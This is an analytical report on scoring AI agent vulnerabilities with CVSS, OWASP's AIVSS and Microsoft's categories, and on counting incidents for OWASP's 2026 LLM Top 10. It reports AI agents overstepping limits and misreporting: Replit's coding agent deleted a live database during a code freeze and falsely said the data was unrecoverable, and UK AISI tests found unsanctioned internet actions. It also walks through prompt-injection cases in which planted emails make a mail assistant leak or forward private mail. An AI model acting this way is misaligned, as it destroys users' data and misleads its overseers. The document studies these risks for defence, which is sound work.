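| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex coordination between agents |
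| Self-modification | Fixed set-up | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

The assessor adds the ten values to get the factor sum. OWASP then prints two formulas, the first for the extra risk from the agent (AARS) and the second for the final score:

```
AARS = (10 - CVSS_Base) * (Factor_Sum / 10) * ThM
AIVSS = (CVSS_Base + AARS) * Mitigation_Factor
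```

The first formula closes part of the gap between the base score and 10. The threat multiplier (ThM) is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a working demonstration, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent protection, 0.83 for partial protection, and 0.67 for strong protection that the developer has tested. OWASP rounds the result to one decimal place and uses the same severity bands as CVSS.

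OWASP works through ten examples, all with a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation.

| Example | CVSS base | Factor sum | AARS | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions make an agent infect internal systems | 9.4 | 9.0 | 0.5 | 9.9 |
| An agent keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session | 8.7 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 9.7 |
| A crafted message causes errors in other agents | 7.1 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 9.4 |
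| An attacker exploits the agent that coordinates all the others | 9.4 | 9.5 | 0.6 | 10.0 |
| A deepfake identity helps to extort a chief executive | 7.4 | 7.5 | 1.9 | 9.3 |
| An employee poisons a public-relations agent's documents | 5.8 | 7.5 | 3.1 | 8.9 |
| False data makes an agent shut off a city's water | 6.9 | 7.5 | 2.3 | 9.2 |
| A compromised software library takes over the agent's computer | 9.3 | 6.5 | 0.4 | 9.7 |
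| Missing logs make an investigation impossible | 5.3 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 8.3 |
| An attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goal, making its answers inaccurate | 2.1 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 7.1 |

All ten end up high or critical, even though three started as medium and one as low. OWASP presents the last example as a case where the agent's set-up, not the technical flaw, is the main source of risk. But the example's base score is questionable. OWASP records active user interaction because "the attacker must engage in a dialogue", but in CVSS this metric concerns people other than the attacker. If nobody else has to take part, the correct value is "none", which would raise the base score and make the agent's contribution look smaller.

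### Microsoft's categories

Microsoft introduced its own approach in Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). The classification table from Microsoft rates a prompt injection by what it achieves and whether the victim has to do anything:

- **Critical:** the attacker steals another user's data or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf, with no user interaction.
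- **Important:** the attacker achieves the same thing, but the user has to click at least once.
- **Content-related issue:** the attacker only influences the output. Microsoft assesses this separately, outside the severity scale.

An assessor can apply these categories without knowing how the model works or adding up ratings. But the categories are broad, so stealing one message and stealing an entire mailbox can both be rated critical.

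The rating can also depend on which type of vulnerability the assessor chooses. Microsoft has a separate entry for extracting another user's inputs to a model, which it rates important if the inputs are confidential and low if they are general or public. A zero-click prompt injection that steals confidential inputs could be rated critical under the prompt injection entry but important under the input extraction entry. Microsoft treats the table as a guideline and also considers how easy the flaw is to exploit, so its staff may use judgement in such cases.

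### Scoring the mail assistant

Suppose the user selects the attacker's email and asks the assistant to summarise it. The same model could be set up to only read mail, to read and send mail, or to read mail and send each message only after the user approves it. The assessments below are illustrative judgements, not OWASP's or Microsoft's.

| CVSS metric | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | The email arrives over the internet |
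| Attack complexity | High | The attacker has to get past the assistant's defences |
| Attack requirements | None | The attack needs no unusual conditions |
| Privileges required | None | Anyone can send an email |
| User interaction | Active | The user selects the planted email |
| Confidentiality | Low if read-only, high if it can send | A displayed link could leak a little; forwarding could leak the whole mailbox |
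| Integrity | Low if read-only, high if it can send | The summary could be false; the attacker could send mail in the user's name |
| Availability | None | The mailbox keeps working |
| Three impacts on subsequent systems | None | The mailbox counts as part of the vulnerable system |

OWASP's examples include both combinations of values. The read-only assistant has the same values as the assistant whose goal shifts, which has a base score of 2.1. An assistant that can send mail has the same values as the deepfake example, which has a base score of 7.4. Approval doesn't change the base score because the attack already requires active interaction.

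For AIVSS, the assessor also has to score the ten factors.

| Factor | Read-only | Can send | Can send with approval | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0 | 1 | 0 | Only the second assistant sends mail by itself |
| Tools | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Sending is a limited form of write access |
| Language | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Text can trigger an action once the assistant can send |
| Context | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | It uses one mailbox |
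| Non-determinism | 1 | 1 | 1 | The model varies and has weak guardrails |
| Opacity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | The log records its calls but not why it made them |
| Persistence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | It remembers only the current session |
| Identity | 0 | 0 | 0 | It always uses the same account |
| Multi-agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | It works alone |
| Self-modification | 0 | 0 | 0 | It can't change itself |
| **Factor sum** | **3.0** | **5.0** | **4.0** | |

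Researchers have demonstrated attacks of this kind, so the threat multiplier is 0.97. With no credit for mitigation, the scores are:

$$\text{Read-only: } 2.1 + (10-2.1)\times 0.30\times 0.97 = 4.399 \approx 4.4$$

$$\text{Can send: } 7.4 + (10-7.4)\times 0.50\times 0.97 = 8.661 \approx 8.7$$

$$\text{With approval: } 7.4 + (10-7.4)\times 0.40\times 0.97 = 8.409 \approx 8.4$$

Permission to send raises the AIVSS score by 4.3 points with no change to the model. The whole increase comes from the CVSS base score, which rises by 5.3 points because sending turns a small loss of confidentiality and integrity into a large one. The agent-specific part of the score falls from 2.3 to 1.3 because the higher base score leaves less room below the maximum of 10.

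This is a problem for OWASP's advice on interpreting the scores. When the agent-specific part is much larger than the base score, OWASP says to restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of concentrating on the technical flaw. But here the agent-specific part is largest, in absolute terms and relative to the base score, for the assistant with the fewest permissions.

Under Microsoft's scheme, the read-only assistant has a content-related issue if the email only changes the summary. The vulnerability in both assistants that can send counts as important, because the user has to select the email. If the user had asked for a summary of the whole inbox, Microsoft might rate the vulnerability in the assistant that sends without approval as critical, as it did EchoLeak.

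| Method | Read-only | Can send | Can send with approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS base score | 2.1, low | 7.4, high | 7.4, high |
| AIVSS without mitigation | 4.4, medium | 8.7, high | 8.4, high |
| Microsoft | Content-related issue | Important | Important |
| Meta's Rule of Two | Two properties | Three properties, so not allowed | Three properties, allowed with supervision |

Meta's rule distinguishes all three configurations without arithmetic, but it isn't a severity score and doesn't help a team decide which of two forbidden agents to fix first.

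### Permanent harm and blast radius

One attack might forward the user's mail to a stranger, while another deletes mail that an administrator can restore from a backup. Many users would consider the leak worse because it is permanent, but none of the three methods necessarily gives it a higher score.

In CVSS, the leak affects confidentiality, while the deletion affects integrity and availability. Each of these metrics can be high, low or none, as Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains. If the two attacks are equally difficult and the assessor rates each impact high, the deletion scores at least as high as the leak. The optional recovery metric doesn't affect the score. Even if it did, it wouldn't settle the comparison, because it describes how well a system can restore its services, and a system can work perfectly after a leak.

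AIVSS has no factor for permanent harm. For a given agent, raising the CVSS base score never lowers the final score, so AIVSS ranks the leak above the deletion only if CVSS does. Microsoft's categories also treat the two attacks alike if deleting the mail counts as a privileged action on the user's behalf.

Blast radius fares little better. OWASP argues that agents expand it, and the tools factor covers how many tools an agent has and how powerful they are. But suppose the assistant runs on a service account that can open every mailbox in the company. It still scores 0 for identity, because the account is fixed. Raising the tools factor from 0.5 to 1 would add only

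$$(10-7.4)\times 0.05\times 0.97 = 0.126,$$

which takes the final score from 8.7 to 8.8. The confidentiality metric is already at its maximum, so it can't reflect the extra mailboxes. An assessor could count them as subsequent systems and raise the base score that way, but another assessor might reasonably not.

A team that cares about these differences should therefore record separately what data the agent can reach and whether someone could undo the harm. OpenAI's "maximum completed effect" is a reasonable starting point.

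### Adding ratings that aren't measurements

AIVSS adds ten ratings as though a half-point increase meant the same in each, but the ratings only put levels in order and don't measure the distance between them. Moving from read-only tools to limited write access, for example, can matter far more than moving from no memory to memory within a session.

OWASP acknowledges part of this problem. It warns that a step from 5.0 to 6.0 doesn't represent the same increase in harm as one from 9.0 to 10.0. It also tells users not to average scores, and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are critical. But this guidance concerns how people use the final score, which the formula has already produced by adding and multiplying the ratings.

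OWASP also says that a difference across a boundary, such as 6.8 and 7.2, remains meaningful. That puts a lot of weight on small judgements. In the example of the assistant whose goal shifts, OWASP gives self-modification the full 1 point because the assistant updates its own goal. By OWASP's own definitions, a full point requires an agent that can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code, so 0.5 seems more appropriate. The score would then be

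$$2.1 + (10-2.1)\times 0.60\times 0.97 = 6.698 \approx 6.7,$$

which changes the rating from high to medium.

There is a further difficulty with agents that score highly on many factors. If $B$ is the base score, $F$ the factor sum, $T$ the threat multiplier and $M$ the mitigation factor, OWASP's formula is equivalent to

$$\text{AIVSS} = M\,[\,10q + (1-q)B\,], \qquad q = \frac{F}{10}\,T.$$

With a factor sum of 7.5, a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation, the score can't fall below 7.3, however minor the flaw. Seven of OWASP's ten examples have a factor sum of at least 7.5, so they would have been rated high or critical whatever their base score. For agents with sums this high, AIVSS mostly measures how powerful the agent is and barely separates serious flaws from minor ones. That may help an organisation choose between agents, but is less useful for deciding which of one agent's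 flaws to fix first.

In CVSS version 4, FIRST avoided part of the problem by having experts compare groups of vulnerabilities instead of adding up fixed values for each metric. CERT/CC's decision-table version, *CVSS v4*, goes further by producing only a severity band. OWASP is developing decision trees for agents that would lead to an action without adding ratings. It intends them to complement AIVSS, not replace it.

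### Counting the same fact twice

Several AIVSS factors tend to change together. Giving the mail assistant permission to send raised its scores for autonomy, tools and language. The same permission had already raised its CVSS score. OWASP tells assessors to base the CVSS impact on everything the agent can reach through its tools and other agents, and then to score tools and multi-agent interactions again.

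Approval can affect the score by reducing autonomy, could also count as a mitigation, and in other scenarios would affect user interaction in CVSS. OWASP doesn't specify whether an assessor who has already reduced autonomy because of approval should also count the approval as a mitigation.

| How the assessor counts approval | AIVSS score | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Lower autonomy only | 8.4 | High |
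| Partial mitigation only | 7.2 | High |
| Lower autonomy and partial mitigation | 7.0 | High |
| Strong mitigation only | 5.8 | Medium |
| Lower autonomy and strong mitigation | 5.6 | Medium |

Strong mitigation requires evidence that the protection works reliably in practice, so an approval screen that users click through without reading would not qualify. Scores for the same weak approval step can still range from 7.0 to 8.4.

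Mitigation can reduce the score by at most a third. OWASP chose this limit because it believes no protection can completely remove the risks that agents add. But the mitigation factor also applies to the CVSS part of the score, which may rate a conventional flaw that a developer can remove entirely. OWASP calls the limit provisional and intends to adjust it when organisations report how well their mitigations work.

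### Likelihood and deployment

Neither CVSS nor AIVSS includes an attack's success rate, although a model that obeys a planted email half the time is much more dangerous than one that obeys once in a thousand attempts. The threat multiplier reflects whether a working attack exists, not how often it works. The non-determinism factor measures how much the agent's behaviour varies, so a model that obeyed every planted instruction could score lower on it than one that obeyed only sometimes.

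FIRST responds that CVSS measures severity, not risk, and that organisations should consider likelihood separately. This is reasonable for ordinary software, where an exploit usually either works or doesn't. OWASP can't rely on this separation as easily, because OWASP argues that assessors of agents must consider how probable an attack is as well as whether it is possible. *CORTEX* (2025), a broader scoring system for AI risks, does multiply likelihood by impact. An assessor using AIVSS would have to report the attack success rate, the success condition and the number of attempts alongside the score.

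The score also depends heavily on who calculates it. A company that sells the mail assistant would assume the worst reasonable case, in which customers let it send mail, and publish a base score of 7.4. For a customer who allows only reading, the appropriate score may be 2.1. CVSS lets customers adjust the score with its environmental metrics. But according to the security company Rapid7 (2023), organisations often skip the optional metrics because calculating them takes time and resources.

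Even a customer's own score can quickly become outdated. If the user connects a new MCP server, the assistant may gain a tool that the assessment didn't cover. OWASP recommends a new assessment after any significant change to the agent's tools, models, memory or connections. Reassessing an agent whose tool list changes every week would be a lot of work, and only someone who knows the system well can score most of the ten factors.

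### Do assessors agree?

Version 0.8 of AIVSS doesn't report a test in which several people independently scored the same agent, or compare scores with the damage from real incidents. Until someone does both, it is hard to know whether scores of 8.7 for one agent and 7.2 for another reflect a difference between the agents or between the assessors.

The closest evidence for the AIVSS formula is a December 2025 survey in which OWASP asked its contributors to rank ten types of risk. They ranked access control first, followed closely by unsafe interaction with critical systems and manipulation of an agent's goals. But the worked example for goal manipulation has the lowest of the ten AIVSS scores. The ranking and the scores may still be consistent, because each example covers only one scenario, but we can't use the survey to confirm the formula.

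The survey's average ratings for the ten risks were close together, differing by at most 31% of the available range. OWASP takes this as support for treating the risks as closely connected and for a "weighted" scoring approach, although its formula gives every factor equal weight. Averages can also be close when people disagree strongly and their answers cancel out. OWASP describes the survey as one piece of evidence among many and doesn't use it to set the scores.

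CVSS has been studied more, but not on this point. NIST (2022) tested how well the CVSS version 3 formula captured the expert opinion of the people who maintain CVSS, whereas people scoring agent vulnerabilities mostly have to agree on the formula's inputs. The study also covered an earlier version of CVSS, and OWASP tells users not to put version 3 scores into AIVSS because the metrics aren't directly comparable.

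Microsoft's categories leave less room for disagreement because assessors have few choices to make, though they could still disagree over whether asking for a summary counts as user interaction. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes another CVSS-like system that Anthropic and several partners are drafting, but it scores jailbreaks, not the actions of an agent hijacked by a third party.

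## How do the added stages change which attacks are counted?

A severity score rates a single flaw, so ranking kinds of risk also requires counting how often each one occurs. Counting is harder for agents because one attack can pass through several stages, and the person recording it may name any of them. The 2026 edition of OWASP's list for LLM applications provides the best evidence of how much that choice matters, because OWASP compared practitioners' opinions with thousands of records of what had gone wrong.

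### How OWASP built the 2026 ranking

Until 2026, OWASP ranked the risks by vote alone. For the new edition, it gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that classifiers were used to process these records and identified 6,639 with enough detail to sort. The other 1,075, or 14%, were not used in the ranking.

The vote counted for 75% of the result and the incidents for 25%. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the project leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to overturn the judgement of people who do the work. If $v_j$ is the standing of category $j$ in the vote and $d_j$ its standing in the incident data, the weighting is

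$$S_j = 0.75\,v_j + 0.25\,d_j.$$

OWASP can't simply have averaged each category's two ranks. Prompt injection came first in the vote but outside the top ten on incidents, so its weighted average rank would be at least $0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 11 = 3.5$. A category that came second on both would average 2 and finish ahead of it. Sensitive information disclosure seems to have come second on both, yet prompt injection stayed first. OWASP may have combined scores instead of ranks, in which case the size of prompt injection's lead in the vote would matter.

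OWASP also groups the ten categories by their place in an attack. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes an outer layer of entry points, a middle layer of amplifiers that carry the attack further, and a core of final impacts.

| Category | Place in an attack | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Reported role of vote and incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Entry point | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten on incidents |
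| Sensitive information disclosure | Final impact | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
| Excessive agency | Amplifier | 6 | 3 | Close agreement |
| Supply chain | Entry point | 3 | 4 | – |
| Data and model poisoning | Entry point | 4 | 5 | – |
| Unbounded consumption | Final impact | 10 | 6 | The vote drove the rise |
| Misinformation | Final impact | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom in the vote, near the top on incidents |
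| Hidden context exposure | Amplifier | 7 | 8 | – |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Amplifier | 8 | 9 | – |
| Improper output handling | Amplifier | 5 | 10 | – |

A category's rank can fall even if its incidents become more common. Three categories rose by a total of nine places, so the others had to fall by a total of nine, and improper output handling fell by five. Advait Patel, a security engineer who spoke to ReversingLabs, says it fell because everything above it became more urgent, not because applications got better at handling output.

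### Why are there so few recorded injections?

OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the argument that teams fight injection hard, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, the low count reflects companies' spending on defence, and the danger is greater than it looks.

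This is plausible, but a low count could also mean that few people attempt the attack. It's also unclear why defences would keep injections out of the record but not leaks. Practitioners ranked sensitive information disclosure second, so they presumably work hard to prevent it too, yet it ranked about as high in the incident data.

Much of the data also came from vulnerability databases, which record flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. EchoLeak, for example, has a public identifier although Microsoft knew of no real attack exploiting it. Better defences can reduce the number of flaws researchers find, but blocking an attack doesn't remove an existing entry.

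A rival explanation is that many injections are recorded as other kinds of incident. If an injected email makes an assistant leak private data, someone who classifies the incident by its final effect will record a disclosure rather than an injection. The word "clean" in OWASP's explanation hints at this.

A separate public dataset shows how this can happen. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, maintained by the GitHub user emmanuelgjr, has an attack-vector field whose possible values include "prompt-injection" and "data-exfiltration", so the field can hold either a cause or an effect. An injection that steals data fits both values. The dataset's total of 7,725 entries is similar to OWASP's, but that doesn't show that OWASP used it.

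The 2026 ranking gives the rival explanation only mixed support. If databases file incidents by their effects, entry points should rank lower by incidents than in the vote, and final impacts should rank higher. Prompt injection and misinformation fit this pattern. But unbounded consumption, also a final impact, rose because of the vote. Misinformation is weak evidence too, because many of its incidents probably involve no attacker, so there was no injection to miss. The same is true of some leaks, such as those that begin when a user accidentally enters confidential data.

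A simple formula shows why the ranking can't settle the question. Let $A$ be the number of attempted injections, $s$ the share that succeed, $p$ the share of successes that reach a public database, and $r$ the share of those that someone files under prompt injection. The recorded total is then

$$N = A \times s \times p \times r.$$

OWASP's explanation is that $s$ is small, while the rival explanation is that $r$ is small. $p$ would also be small if vendors fixed injections privately. A category's rank depends only on $N$, so we can't tell from it which factor is responsible.

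Researchers could at least estimate $r$ from the underlying records by taking a random sample of incidents filed as disclosure or excessive agency and checking how many began with an injection. If many did, the rival explanation would account for part of the gap. If almost none did, OWASP's explanation would look stronger, but supporting it would still require figures on blocked attempts, which public databases rarely contain.

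The number of categories also affects the counts. Some incidents fell outside the top ten, so OWASP must have used at least eleven categories. Respan reports that OWASP chose not to create separate entries for several newer risks, including attacks hidden in images or audio, which it placed under prompt injection. If the classifiers counted such attacks separately before OWASP merged the categories, that alone would have lowered prompt injection's total.

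### Software flaws enter and misleading text drops out

When a model can use tools, faults in the software behind those tools become faults in the system. The GitHub dataset counts any publicly disclosed vulnerability in an AI or agent "stack" as an incident, and its maintainer finds these by searching vulnerability databases for 56 keywords. OpenClaw's one-click takeover would qualify, although MITRE's summary doesn't describe anyone deceiving the model. An ordinary coding error in an MCP server would also qualify, even if the same error in a web server would never be counted as an AI incident.

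A growing total may mean that developers are connecting more software to models, not that models are becoming easier to manipulate. The dataset also includes an entry for each probe in garak, an Nvidia program that tests language models for weaknesses, and for each attack plugin or strategy in promptfoo, another testing program. A new test could therefore increase the total without anyone being attacked.

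Injections that only change what the model writes, such as one that falsifies the mail assistant's summary, can go uncounted as prompt injections because vendors may treat them as content problems. If the user acted on the summary and lost money, a database of AI harms might still include the case, but a classifier could reasonably file it under misinformation rather than prompt injection.

The two changes affect comparisons between years. Suppose a database has 100 injections in one year, 60 of which only changed the model's text. The next year, its maintainers stop accepting text-only cases, start accepting flaws in tool servers, and find 80 of these flaws. If the number of injections of each kind stayed the same, the database's total would rise from 100 to 120, while the number of injections it counts would fall from 100 to 40.

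### One event in several categories

An attack that passes through several stages can belong to several categories. The sample record in the GitHub dataset has four OWASP labels: prompt injection and excessive agency from the 2025 list for LLM applications, and goal hijack and tool misuse from the list for agents. Adding up the category totals would count that incident four times.

OWASP's own incident reports can also lead to double counting. According to the website Claw Times, OWASP's round-up for early 2026 describes eight incidents and maps each one to both lists. A reader who combined the lists would have at least 16 category entries for eight incidents.

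Even after duplicate reports are removed, one attack can be counted in more than one category. The GitHub dataset merges records that share a vulnerability identifier, a source identifier or a web reference, as well as records with similar titles dated within a year of each other. The merged record keeps every category from the originals and the highest severity. If one report calls an attack prompt injection and another calls it excessive agency, merging them leaves one record that counts once in each category.

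The merging rules can also combine records of different attacks, because citing the same article URL is enough for two records to be merged. This is a particular risk for round-ups, which describe many incidents on one page.

How to interpret OWASP's ranking depends on whether the classifiers could assign more than one category to a record. Allowing only one category avoids double counting but forces them to choose between cause and effect. If they could assign several, an injection that leads to a leak can appear under both categories, and the rival explanation becomes less convincing.

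### Harmful actions without an attacker

Counts of attacks traditionally leave out accidents, but excessive agency and misinformation can both occur without an attacker. OWASP added a database of AI harms to its vulnerability records, which allowed it to include many more such cases.

MIT's *Incident overview* uses a language model to classify incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The model tagged about half of the incidents as intentionally caused, but these aren't necessarily attacks on an AI system. For example, a scammer can use a deepfake without attacking the model that made it. Only 2% of incidents were classified as occurring before deployment. Dividing incidents by stages in the system's life would therefore reveal little about attacks on agents, because nearly all the incidents fall in the same stage.

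*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, an article by the security company Mend.io, claims that the most expensive failures in the incident record had no attacker. The ranking doesn't support this, because it reflects the number of incidents in each category, not their cost.

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, published in August 2026, give a count that includes the number of runs. Across 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, and these occurred in 10 of the runs. The average was

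$$\frac{19}{122} \approx 0.16$$

actions per run, while the share of runs with at least one was

$$\frac{10}{122} \approx 8.2\%.$$

The second figure is the better estimate of how often a run went wrong, because the first counts some runs more than once. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 4.5% to 14.4%. The result applies to the agents, tasks and internet access in those tests, and an agent in an ordinary office could do better or worse. An agent can also take an unsanctioned action without causing harm.

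An incident database could record these tests as one published finding, ten runs or 19 actions. Each count would be accurate, but an analyst who compared one database's count of findings with another's count of actions would see a large difference unrelated to safety.

In a case outside testing, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, reported in July 2025 that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database during a code freeze, after he had told it to make no changes. The agent also told him, wrongly, that the data couldn't be recovered. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, so that the agent could work without access to real records.

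The deletion wouldn't count as a prompt injection because no stranger had planted instructions. A vulnerability database might also omit it because no attacker exploited a flaw. But it is a clear example of excessive agency, since the agent could change data it didn't need to change. Accidents like this help developers decide what permissions to grant, but are less useful for estimating how active attackers are.

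### Filing the mail assistant in three ways

Suppose someone plants an email that makes a mail assistant forward private mail to an attacker. This is prompt injection when classified by cause, excessive agency when classified by the stage that made the damage possible, and sensitive information disclosure when classified by effect. A database could record it as one event or as three category entries.

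The differences become clearer with more events. Suppose a company records these five in a month:

| Event | Cause | Last stage reached | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planted email makes the assistant forward private mail | Prompt injection | Action execution | Private data disclosed |
| A planted email makes the assistant write a false summary | Prompt injection | Tool return | User misled |
| A planted email leads to a forwarding call, which the application blocks | Prompt injection | Tool return | None |
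| Malicious code in the reading tool copies the inbox | Malicious tool | Action execution | Private data disclosed |
| The assistant misunderstands its user and deletes the wrong messages | Model error | Action execution | Mail lost |

Here are the totals:

| Method of filing | Totals | Events with an entry |
|---|---|---|
| By cause | 3 prompt injection, 1 malicious tool, 1 model error | 5 |
| By stage | 3 action execution, 2 tool return | 5 |
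| By effect | 2 disclosure, 1 user misled, 1 loss of mail | 4 |

Prompt injection accounts for 60% of events when they are classified by cause and none when they are classified by effect. Only the forwarded mail is both one of the three injections and one of the three events at action execution, so the equal counts do not describe the same events. Adding all the entries together would give a total of 14, although there are only five events.

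A fix also changes each total differently. If the company removes the forwarding tool, the first event stops at the tool return. Action executions then fall from three to two and disclosures from two to one, while injections stay at three. The effect of OWASP's defence is therefore much easier to see in databases that record only harm than in those that also include blocked attempts, which would still show the injections.

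### What would make counts comparable?

The GitHub dataset already has several useful fields. It separates real attacks from research, tests and disclosed vulnerabilities, and it distinguishes the date of an event from the date someone disclosed it. The maintainer's announcement, also titled *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, describes a quality label for whether an entry is curated, reviewed or automatic. For comparable counts of attacks on agents, a record would need more:

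| What to record | What it would make possible |
|---|---|
| One identifier for each event, and a published rule for merging reports | Counting events instead of articles or category labels |
| Whether the entry is an attack, an accident, a demonstration, a test or a software flaw | Separating harm from the possibility of harm |
| Cause, every stage reached and effect, in separate fields | Finding an injection even when it ended as a leak |
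| Whether an attacker took part, with "unknown" as an option | Keeping accidents without treating them as attacks |
| What stopped the event, if anything did | Testing whether defences explain a low count |
| The model, application version, tools and permissions | Comparing similar agents |
| The edition of each taxonomy, and who or what chose the category | Noticing when a new definition or classifier has changed the total |
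| The number of runs or users observed, and over what period | Calculating a rate |

Some of this information is hard to obtain. Companies may not want to disclose which permissions an agent had, and an investigator may not be able to tell whether a strange tool call came from planted text or the model's own mistake. Blocked attempts are so numerous that a public database would probably need to list monthly totals instead of individual attempts.

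The most serious gap is the missing number of runs, because without it even perfectly classified incidents can't show whether agents are becoming safer. If recorded thefts double while the number of agents grows tenfold, the rate per agent falls by 80%. UK AISI can calculate a rate because it knows how many runs it carried out. OWASP's 6,639 incidents come from an unknown number of deployments, so they can show which problems people report most often but not how likely an agent is to have them.
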